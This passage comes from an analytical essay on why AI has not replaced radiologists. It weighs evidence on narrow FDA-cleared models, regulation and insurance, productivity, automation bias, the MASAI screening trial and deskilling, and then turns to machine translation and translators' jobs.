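Hospitals also offered 1,478 training posts in diagnostic and interventional radiology in 2026, 5% more than in 2025 (Radiology Business, *Match Day 2026*, 2026). But the number of applicants for diagnostic radiology has fallen by 15.5% since 2023, according to APDR, the association of radiology programme directors. The main training routes had one unfilled post in 2022 and 35 in 2026 (AuntMinnie, 2026). Some students may be taking Hinton's advice, though these figures don't show why they chose other specialties.

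### Narrow software and unfamiliar hospitals

Limits on what software can do, or is legally allowed to do, can explain why radiologists kept their work, but the increase in that work must have another cause, such as cheaper scans or older patients.

Radiology software has covered only a narrow range of tasks. By 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared more than 700 radiology models, but Mousa says that most look for a single finding in one type of image, such as lung nodules on a chest CT. About 60% of the models are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, and scans for these conditions make up a minority of US imaging.

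Running many narrow models together doesn't replace a full reading, because their false alarms accumulate. Suppose a hospital runs 20 models on each scan, and each gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy patients. If the errors are independent, a healthy patient has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of setting off at least one alarm. Somebody then has to work out which alarms matter.

Models also lose accuracy when they are used at a different hospital, where equipment and data recording may differ. Mousa reports that performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points. Among models in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital. Developers also tend to leave blurred or ambiguous images out of their training data. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding because they leave bright streaks on the image.

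Hospitals need to check how well AI software works on their own patients, which creates new work. In December 2026, the American College of Radiology (ACR) launched an accreditation scheme for facilities that use AI, according to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026).

The software is becoming less narrow. In September 2026, DeepHealth received FDA clearance for a tool that marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays (Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026)). The company built it on a foundation model, a general model that developers can adapt to many tasks. Other products also draft the report. The FDA gave "breakthrough" status to Aidoc's drafting tool in June (Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026)) and to a similar one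 in November (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026)). That status speeds up review but doesn't allow a company to sell the product. Narrowness was a good explanation for the first decade after Hinton's prediction, but it is becoming weaker, at least for chest X-rays. Broader coverage alone doesn't solve the problem of accuracy at new hospitals.

### What regulators and insurers require

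The FDA has different requirements for software that assists a doctor and software that works alone. Mousa describes them roughly as follows:

| | Assistive software | Autonomous software |
|---|---|---|
| Who reads the image | A licensed physician, who also signs the report | The software |
| What the maker has to show | That it performs as well as tools already on sale | That it rejects blurred images, unusual scanners and cases outside its competence |
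| Example | DeepHealth's chest X-ray tool | IDx-DR, an eye-screening device |

The standard for autonomous software is higher because a hidden defect could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes, met that standard by doing a very limited job. It is only for adults who have never been diagnosed with retinopathy, and it needs two photographs of at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. If glare, a small pupil or poor focus spoils them, the software has to stop and refer the patient to an eye specialist. Such conditions are much harder to write for a chest CT, which might show dozens of different problems.

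Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Medicare and Medicaid (the public scheme for people on low incomes) pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. A hospital that let software read scans alone, even software with clearance, would save the radiologist's time but lose the payment.

Payment rules have influenced radiologists' use of software before. In 2001, Medicare began paying extra for mammograms that radiologists read with computer-aided detection, an early kind of image-reading software. By 2010, radiologists used it on about 74% of US mammograms, according to Mousa, even though large studies found that it did not help them detect more cancers.

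Europe has gone further than the US in letting software read mammograms alone. In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara announced the first EU certification for software that closes breast-screening cases without a radiologist (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*). The software writes the report for mammograms it classes as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist reads each of the others. The certificate covers only organised screening, not women with symptoms.

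European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, so screening 10,000 women takes 20,000 readings. If the software cleared half of the women, 10,000 readings would remain, or 5,000 if only one radiologist read each of the other mammograms. But Constantin notes that Vara's main study tested a different way of using the software, so it is weaker evidence for this use.

Insurers are another obstacle in the US. Mousa reports that malpractice policies now often cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, and that the insurer Berkley has an exclusion called "Absolute AI". Insurers worry that one faulty program could harm many patients at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 radiologists, each with an independent 2% chance of a claim each year. It can expect about 20 claims a year and will almost never face more than 35. If it covers 1,000 clinics that use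 the same software, and there is a 2% chance each year of a defect that leads to a claim at every clinic, the expected number is still 20, but the insurer could face 1,000 claims in one year.

An insurer could therefore refuse to cover software that makes fewer mistakes than radiologists. The exclusions are evidence that a role is reserved for humans, but they are poor evidence that humans read scans better. A vendor may also be able to get around them by accepting liability itself. The maker of IDx-DR carries its own liability insurance and promises to compensate clinics for the software's errors if they used it as the FDA label requires. Other vendors could make the same promise if they were confident enough in their products.

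### How faster reading can create more work

Reading scans is only part of many radiologists' jobs. Mousa cites a 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals, who spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They also supervised examinations, discussed results with other doctors, taught trainees and reviewed requests for scans.

Suppose reading takes about 36% of the time a radiologist spends on each scan, and software halves that reading time while the other work stays the same. Total time per scan falls by 18%, so each radiologist can handle about 22% more scans. If the number of scans rises by more than that, hospitals need more radiologists than before.

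Demand may have risen this much when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. Mousa reports that within a year of the change, radiologists at Vancouver General became 27% more productive with plain X-rays and 98% more productive with CT. After departments went digital, the typical wait for an X-ray report fell from 76 hours to 38 for patients sent home from emergency departments. Doctors also found new uses for scans. Whole-body CT, once reserved for exceptional trauma cases, became a common choice.

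In the US, imaging per 1,000 insured patients rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, and Mousa says no radiologists lost their jobs to the switch to digital images. That increase more than offsets a 27% gain in productivity, but not the 98% gain for CT, where use would have had to nearly double to keep radiologists equally busy. Scanners also became faster in these years, so digital images were not the only reason for the growth.

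AI has probably not had a comparable effect on demand so far. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that radiologists' caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025, and attributes part of the rise to AI tools that made imaging cheaper and faster. But an investigation cited by Mousa estimated that only 48% of radiologists used AI in 2024. Employers don't seem to treat it as central to the job, either. In *Radiologist job listing analysis reveals employer patterns*, Carey reports that 82.4% of the 4,333 listings RadBoard studied from early 2026 did not mention AI.

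The 36% figure is also weak support for the idea that radiologists can move to other tasks. It comes from an old study of three hospitals, and a reader who commented on Mousa's essay pointed out that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read scans. In RadBoard's data, 49.3% of openings at groups owned by private equity required no physical presence, compared with 12.8% at hospital systems. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist who co-founded the company Rad AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he read 150 to 200 imaging studies per night shift.

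The share of radiologists who do no interventional work, meaning hands-on procedures, rose from a third in 2008 to half in 2023, according to a Neiman Institute study covered in Imaging Technology News' *Interventional Radiology Continues to be Increasingly Concentrated Among Fewer Radiologists* (2026).

Radiologists who spend most of the day reading scans are more exposed to automation. If reading time halved, a radiologist who spends 90% of the day reading could handle 82% more scans, compared with 22% more for one who spends about 36% of the day reading. Demand would have to grow almost four times as much to keep the same number of these heavy readers employed.

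### Older patients and a limited supply of radiologists

Much of the growth in imaging would probably have happened without AI. The American population has aged, and older people need more scans. More people also have health insurance than before the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 law that expanded coverage.

Supply has been slow to respond. Training usually takes five or six years after medical school, so a training post added today won't produce a radiologist until the early 2030s. ACR also reports that the share of radiologists leaving the workforce each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022. Among about 36,000 radiologists, that increase means roughly 500 more departures a year, equal to about a third of the training posts on offer.

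Radiologists' pay has risen and vacancies have stayed open for a long time, as one would expect when scans increase but the number of radiologists per person barely changes. This shows that radiologists are scarce, but not that AI made them more valuable. If software let each radiologist read many more scans, it could end the shortage and lower pay even if nobody lost their job.

The Neiman Institute expects the shortage to last. If radiologists keep leaving at the recent rate and training posts don't increase, it projects that the number of radiologists will grow by 20.9% by 2055, while imaging will grow by between 17% for MRI and 25% for CT. The comparison assumes that each radiologist will read about as many scans in 2055 as now, and AI could easily change that.

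### The dispute over Mitchell Katz's claim

Some hospital managers think rules are already the main obstacle. Mitchell Katz, a doctor who runs New York City's 11 public hospitals, told a panel on March 25, 2026 that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if hospitals take on "the regulatory challenge". Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace* reports that Katz wanted AI to read breast scans first and radiologists to check the abnormal ones. This is close to what Vara's certificate allows.

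David Lubarsky, who runs a hospital network north of New York City, supported Katz. He said that for women not at high risk, a negative result from the network's AI is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. But most women screened don't have cancer. If 50 in 10,000 did, a program that called every scan normal would be wrong only 50 times in 10,000. To show that the AI is better than radiologists, Lubarsky would need the radiologists' error rate for the same women, and the number of healthy women that the AI and the radiologists each wrongly called back.

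Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that AI-only readings would immediately lead to patient harm and deaths. He gave no figures, and the claim is very broad. Software might be safe for clearing normal mammograms but dangerous for reading abdominal CTs.

Jack Brunner, who heads radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, argued that replacing radiologists would save too little to matter. According to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, Brunner said that radiology labour costs less than 1% of the department's $9.2 billion budget. Replacing every radiologist would therefore save less than $92 million a year, compared with a projected deficit of $1.2 billion. Savings near that limit would not close the deficit, but they would still be more than enough to interest a hospital manager.

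Brunner also said the technology isn't ready, and predicted that lawyers, legislators and lobbying groups would fight any change in the rules. If that prediction is right, radiologists could keep their role for some time after the technology is ready, which partly supports Katz's view of what protects them.

The most careful reply was *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* by Rishi Seth, a radiologist who works for Rad AI. Seth argues that removing the radiologist leaves nobody clearly responsible for a missed diagnosis. The hospital, the referring doctor and the software company could each blame the others, and software companies currently disclaim responsibility for diagnoses. Seth thinks AI will very probably become able to read some scans alone, but wants tests in varied hospitals and clear liability rules before it does so.

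Accountability seems to justify caution more than it justifies keeping a radiologist on every scan permanently. The IDx-DR arrangement shows that a company can accept financial responsibility for its software, but a company can't lose a medical licence, and patients may want a person who can explain what went wrong.

Everyone in this argument has an interest in the outcome. If software replaced radiologists, hospital managers would save money and radiologists would lose work. Seth's employer sells software to radiologists. The sharpest disagreement is over whether software alone is good enough, and better data could settle that.

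### How to tell whether rules or skill protect the role

As in chess, a direct test of whether radiologists still improve patients' results needs a machine-only group for comparison. It should also use hospitals that did not supply the training data and count every important finding on each scan, including those nobody was looking for. If radiologists made no difference to patients' results but the law still required them, that part of the role would depend on the law. Trials of AI-supported screening partly answer this question, but many of them keep a radiologist in every group.

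Vara's certificate offers a natural experiment. Screening programmes that adopt the software can track how many women develop cancer between screenings, since some of these will be cancers that screening missed. If radiologists' reading hours fall and missed cancers don't rise, reading clearly normal mammograms no longer depended on human skill. A rise in missed cancers would support Suhail. If programmes keep paying for a radiologist after they are free to stop, liability, patients' wishes or doubts about the software are probably why the role persists.

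In the US, drafting tools could provide similar evidence, because hospitals can compare each draft with the report the radiologist signs. If radiologists rarely change the drafts, their signature may be a formality, or they may be missing errors. Hospitals would need to follow up patients to find out whether the draft or the signed report was right. The answer will probably differ by task. Radiologists who read screening mammograms from home could lose most of their work to a rule change that hardly affects colleagues who perform biopsies.

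## What radiologists add when AI reads the same scan

Radiologists have worked alongside image-reading software for more than 25 years. According to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, the FDA first approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms in 1998. CAD marks suspicious areas for the radiologist to check. It did well in early tests, but in everyday use it led to more biopsies without finding more invasive cancers.

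### Computer-aided mammography

*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reported one of the promising tests in 2003. Nineteen radiologists read 120 sets of mammograms, including 31 from women whose cancer had been missed or was not yet visible at screening. With CAD, they identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings, up from 32.2% without it. They also recalled more of the healthy women for further tests, 23.9% instead of 16.9%.

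That looks like a fair trade when a quarter of the women have cancer, but in real screening only about 5 in 1,000 do. For every 2,000 women screened, the same changes would then find one more cancer and recall about 140 more healthy women. The true ratio was probably much lower, because radiologists recall far fewer women in practice than in tests. But the calculation shows how a tool that looks good in a test can be less useful in a clinic.

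The software also marked 73 of the 89 healthy cases. At that rate, a radiologist screening 1,000 women would see marks on the scans of more than 800 healthy women and at most five women with cancer. Ignoring the marks becomes a sensible habit, but it will lead the radiologist to ignore some correct ones too.

A 2008 British trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, compared one radiologist using CAD with two radiologists, the usual arrangement in Europe. The two methods found nearly the same number of cancers, but the single radiologist with CAD recalled slightly more women for further tests.

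American clinics instead added CAD to the single radiologist who already read each mammogram. MDedge's *Computer aided detection cut mammogram accuracy* describes how Fenton and colleagues compared results before and after clinics installed the software. Biopsies rose by nearly 20%. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared, fell from 90% to 87%. Sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, rose slightly, but the change was not statistically significant and came mostly from carcinoma in situ, which has not spread into surrounding tissue.

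*Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* summarises a larger study of 323,973 women from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with computer-aided detection (CAD) and 87.3% without it.

### Chest X-rays with and without AI

CAD was weak at reading scans, so its failure doesn't show what happens when the software is better than most of its users. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 227 professional radiologists and an academic AI model trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays.

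Radiologists read X-rays alone, with the AI's probability for each abnormality, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. In the largest group, 159 radiologists each read X-rays from 60 patients, 15 under each condition, with the conditions in random order. Because each radiologist worked under all four conditions, differences in skill between them could not distort the comparison.

This design could not show how the AI changed a radiologist's assessment of a particular patient. A second group of 33 radiologists therefore read the same 60 patients' scans under every condition, with at least two weeks between readings so they would forget their earlier answers. A third group of 35 read 50 patients' scans without AI and then again with it.

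Many chest abnormalities have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer. "Accuracy" in this study means agreement with those specialists.

The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its probabilities, their answers moved about 18% closer to the AI's but were no more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, however, cut their average error by 4%. An ideal combination of the radiologist's answer and the AI's would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists, an improvement on the AI alone.

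The average stayed flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent. They got worse when the AI gave a mid-range probability, or when they had been confident before seeing its answer that nothing was wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. To measure the first, they estimated how much weight radiologists gave to each source, using log-odds, a scale on which independent pieces of evidence add up:

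final log-odds = 0.26 × evidence from the AI + 0.88 × radiologist's own log-odds

Both weights would be 1 for someone who used the evidence correctly. The radiologists gave the AI about a quarter of the correct weight. That mistake alone would have made the AI less useful to them, but it would not have made them worse.

The radiologists' other mistake was to treat the AI's answer as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose 15% of patients have an abnormality. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the probability at 50%, and the AI puts it at 30%. A radiologist using the weights above would move up to about 56%, because 30% is twice the usual rate. But the AI's 30% already reflects the shadow, so it may be a reason to move down. The real radiologists made the same mistake. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, they tended to raise their own, but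 the ideal combination would have lowered it.

### When to leave a case to one reader

These mistakes led Agarwal and colleagues to ask whether the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with AI should read each case. They assumed that a radiologist's time cost $10 per patient. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, the best policy was to let the AI decide almost every case alone if a missed diagnosis cost less than $100. As that cost rose, the best policy gave radiologists up to 51% of cases, and in most of those they did better without seeing the AI's answer.

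The AI alone did best on cases where it predicted with high confidence that nothing was wrong, but radiologists alone did better on many of the cases where its prediction was uncertain. Radiologists took about 4% longer when they saw the AI's answer.

A hospital would find this policy hard to copy. It covers one abnormality at a time, while a chest X-ray can show many, so a radiologist might have to look at the image anyway. The policy also depends on radiologists continuing to make the same mistakes. If radiologists made ideal use of the AI's answers, the best policy would give many more cases to a radiologist and AI together, so training radiologists to use AI might help more than dividing the cases between them. About 48% of the radiologists improved with AI, but neither experience nor unaided accuracy predicted which ones. According to a later analysis that Agarwal and colleagues cite,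 radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more.

The radiologists' clearest contribution was the clinical history, because the AI saw only the image. It lacked the history partly because privacy rules make such records hard to collect for training. A newer system that reads the notes as well as the X-ray would remove much of the radiologists' advantage, since that advantage came more from having the history than from the radiologists themselves.

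### Following wrong suggestions

Agarwal's radiologists gave the AI too little weight, but radiologists in other experiments showed automation bias, accepting an AI's errors too readily. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a rating supposedly suggested by an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

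| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread most of the wrongly labelled images. Every image came with a suggestion, so the gap between the columns reflects both the harm from bad advice and the help from good advice.

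As the first column shows, radiologists also rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions, in addition to accepting too many wrong ones. The suggestions in the main set were right 70% of the time. The table implies that the inexperienced radiologists were right about 62% of the time overall, and the very experienced about 71%. If the very experienced radiologists treated a 95% accurate AI the same way, they would be right only about 80% of the time. They would probably defer more to a better system, but they would then catch fewer of its remaining errors.

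AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a newer experiment in which ten readers read 60 mammograms unaided, then read the same ones with a commercial AI tool six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool.

The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. Readers looked around slightly less, with fixations falling from 0.47 to 0.44 per second and the average fixation shortening from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, takes the results to mean that the lack of an AI mark narrowed the readers' search, but such small changes can hardly explain why sensitivity nearly halved. Some readers may have looked straight at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

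False alarms did less harm in that study. On healthy images that the AI had wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39% with AI and 21% without it. Readers may be worse at noticing what the software missed than at judging what it marked. Less experienced doctors can be misled by both kinds of error. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false marks on brain scans cut the share of readings that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 63% to 23%. Very experienced readers did not change their ratings.

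Researchers include far more AI errors in these experiments than a clinic would see, so that they have enough to study. Correct suggestions can also help. RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms* describes a study in which 12 radiologists were more accurate with AI on 150 mammograms and spent more time looking at the actual lesions. Whether AI helps overall depends on how often it is right in practice, which reading tests can't measure.

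Pesapane recommends forming an opinion before looking at the AI's output. That should limit automation bias, but it doesn't ensure that people use the output well. In the studies that Campagner and colleagues checked, clinicians answered first and still made poor use of an AI that was more accurate than they were. Dratsch, quoted in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), suggested showing users how confident the system is and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions.

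### Pulmonary embolism in a working hospital system

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines how radiologists used AI in their regular work. It covers 117,063 CT scans that 389 radiologists signed at eight sites of one American hospital system between 2012 and 2024. Doctors had ordered the scans because they suspected a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung arteries. The sites introduced an FDA-cleared AI tool between August 2019 and July 2022. When the tool detects a clot, it shows an orange alert and moves the scan to the top of the queue.

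On average, radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily. But the rarity of clots could produce most of this gap. Across all scans read with AI, the results were:

| | Radiologist diagnosed a clot | Radiologist found no clot |
|---|---|---|
| AI flagged a clot | 8.9% | 1.7% |
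| AI found no clot | 1.6% | 87.8% |

Radiologists disagreed with the AI on about the same number of flagged and unflagged scans. The AI flagged only 10.6% of scans, so disagreements on 1.7% of all scans amount to 16% of the flagged ones. Nearly the same number of disagreements amounts to under 2% of the unflagged scans. The percentages would differ this way even if radiologists trusted both kinds of result equally.

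Radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's positive results in the first year and about 12% by the second. The rate then roughly levelled off.

Radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. It is impossible to tell which from the rejection rate without knowing which flags were correct. If 88 of every 100 flags were real clots, a radiologist who went from rejecting 30 to rejecting only the 12 false alarms had learned to use the tool. If only 70 were real, the original 30 rejections might all have been right, and a radiologist who now rejects 12 accepts at least 18 false alarms. The tool's interface also improved during the study, and the group of radiologists changed, so these changes may explain part of the decline.

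Follow-up scans can't settle whether the radiologist or the AI was right either. Only 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days, and they were probably not typical. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI did not flag, both found no clot in 54% of the second scans. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have cleared the clot. An independent panel could settle this by rereading a sample of flagged scans from each year without seeing the AI's result or the original report.

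Even after five years, some radiologists still rejected about half of the AI's positive results, while others rejected almost none. Part of that spread is noise, since a radiologist who sees only four positive results and rejects two has a rejection rate of 50%. But large differences among radiologists who see many positive results would mean that a patient's diagnosis depended partly on who was on duty, and that some radiologists were using the tool badly.

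After radiologists began using the AI, patients' death rates stayed roughly the same, and radiologists still diagnosed a clot on about 10% of scans. This is some reassurance that the tool did no great harm. It is weak evidence of a benefit, or of what the radiologists' overrides contributed, because the study had no group of patients whose scans only the AI read.

### The MASAI trial

The best evidence from real screening comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard reading by two radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the final results.

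In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read each low-risk mammogram, and two read each high-risk one. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that this reduced readings by 44%, a figure from an earlier analysis of the trial. If standard screening takes two readings per woman, a 44% reduction leaves about 1.1, so the great majority of women in the AI group had a single reader.

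| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. They were the trial's main outcome because they include the cancers that screening missed and are often aggressive. The AI group had 12% fewer of them. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) attributes this to the AI. So does Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast imaging specialist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026).

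Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to test non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a chosen margin. They set the margin at 20%, so the upper end of the confidence interval for the ratio of the two interval cancer rates had to be below 1.20. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI-supported method passed. But the trial did not establish that the method reduces interval cancers, because the results are consistent with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The difference of 11 cancers is smaller than its standard error, which is about 13.

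The increase in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it also needs careful interpretation. The trial calculated sensitivity as the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so finding more cancers at screening raises it even if interval cancers don't fall. With 338 cancers found at screening and the same 93 interval cancers as in the standard group, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%, which is more than two thirds of the improvement.

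Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the standard group. Many of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. Later screening rounds should help show whether the AI only brought diagnoses forward, in which case the standard group should catch up.

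MASAI is still strong evidence that one radiologist with AI can replace two for most mammograms, at least with experienced readers. Automation bias didn't cancel the benefit. Hospitals seem convinced, since Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun using AI in screening. But a radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, so it can't show what that radiologist contributed. Gommers told ecancer that the study does not support replacing professionals with AI.

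### AI as second reader, or as the only reader

In February 2025 the UK government announced EDITH, a trial planned for nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites, to test whether AI could allow one specialist to do the work of two. The trial could be large enough to settle whether using AI reduces interval cancers, which MASAI left open. With 350,000 women in each group and MASAI's rates, a real 12% reduction would mean about 74 fewer interval cancers, or just over two standard errors. Like MASAI, though, the trial would not test whether the first radiologist is necessary.

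An earlier Swedish study, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023), came closer to testing AI alone. Two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of 55,581 women. The two radiologists together led to the detection of 250 cancers, one radiologist and the AI led to 261, and the AI alone led to 246.

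On those figures, adding one radiologist to the AI found 15 more cancers, an increase of about 6%. That is a small gain over 55,581 readings, about one additional cancer for every 3,700 mammograms the radiologist read. Even the AI-only figure involved people, because radiologists discussed each mammogram flagged by any reader before deciding whether to recall the patient. The study is therefore stronger evidence for letting AI decide which mammograms need attention than for letting it decide who has cancer.

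*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 past examinations. Sending only the higher-risk ones to radiologists could have cut human reading by about 70%, while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. Because this estimate comes from past scans, a live programme might do better, if radiologists used the time they saved on difficult cases, or worse, if its equipment or patients differed.

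Both studies agree with Agarwal and colleagues' X-ray experiment, in which the AI did best alone when it predicted with high confidence that nothing was wrong. Radiologists add least when reading clearly normal images. The evidence for removing them from uncertain or suspicious cases is much weaker.

### Whether doctors lose skill

A radiologist who relies on AI may also become worse at reading without it, which is called deskilling. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software highlights possible growths on live video of the bowel. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. They compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in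 the three months after.

The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648. The difference is about 2.6 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Deskilling is only one possible cause, because the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with AI, and other things changed at the same time. Critics point out that the centres went from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI, and hurried or tired doctors may find fewer growths. The patients may also have differed. Doctors using AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the 28.4% they had found earlier without it. Either the doctors had lost more skill than the software could make up for, or adenomas had become harder to find or less common.

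The speed of the decline is another reason for doubt, because the doctors were experienced and seem unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma within three months. They may instead have paid less attention once they were used to working with the software. That would be just as harmful to patients but easier to reverse. A better study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, then test both groups without it over several years.

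Trainees face a different risk, that of never acquiring the skill. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, calls this "never-skilling" and suggests that trainees interpret each image before seeing the AI's assessment. Nobody has yet shown how large the problem is in radiology. A department that followed Wu's advice and kept the first answers could measure it by comparing how well its trainees read unaided with how well earlier trainees, who learned without AI, did.

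## Translation after machine translation

Translators have lost far more work to machines than radiologists have, and they have faced automation for longer. Researchers demonstrated translation on an IBM computer in 1954, but a critical report in 1966 led to cuts in US funding. Google launched Google Translate in 2006, released it as a phone app in 2010 and began moving it to neural networks in 2016. Since late 2022, people have also used general language models such as ChatGPT to translate.

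### Where machines match professional translators

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares translation systems every year. Annotators mark the errors in each translation, and for most languages they also score each passage from 0 to 100. The organisers usually enter a professional's translation as well. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) compared the rankings from three years in which annotators had marked errors in detail. The professional came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023. In 2024, the best machine outscored the professional in all three pairs.

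Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report results for 16 language pairs, 15 of which included a professional translation. The professional finished first or tied for first in six of the 15. These are some of the average scores:

| Translation | Professional | Best machine |
|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
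| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 |
| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |

The professionals' largest lead was in Icelandic, which has few speakers and therefore little text to train machines on. But language size doesn't explain every result, since the professional also won in Japanese. In Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, both did poorly, with the professional scoring 9.6 and the best machine 9.8.

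Some of the machines' wins are less certain than the scores suggest. Different annotators' scores for the same English–Chinese translations correlated at only 0.23, compared with 0.69 for Icelandic. A single annotator scored all the Czech–German translations. Kocmi and colleagues also point out that their professionals' work may not have been checked as thoroughly as a sworn translation or a published novel. The results therefore show that in many languages machines match ordinary commercial translation, which is what most translators sell.

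Machines did worst on speech, partly because they worked from automatic transcripts that contained mistakes. The top system for Estonian scored 71.0 on speech and 96.8 on fiction. WMT (2025) described general translation between major languages as nearly human in quality, but consistent terminology in science, finance and law as far from solved. These assessments predate the current models, which are probably better at both speech and terminology.

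The ranking also depends on how people measure quality. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) found that machine translations had surpassed the human one in accuracy, but that different scoring methods ranked the systems differently.

### Google Translate and US translators' jobs

Translators were already losing work to machine translation when it was much worse than they were. Llanos-Paredes and Frey studied translators' employment in 695 local US labour markets after Google released its Translate app in 2010. The app reached the whole country at once, so national figures can't separate its effect from other changes after 2010. They therefore compared areas with different levels of uptake, which they measured by regional interest in Google Translate. If machine translation displaces translators, their employment should have grown more slowly where interest was higher.

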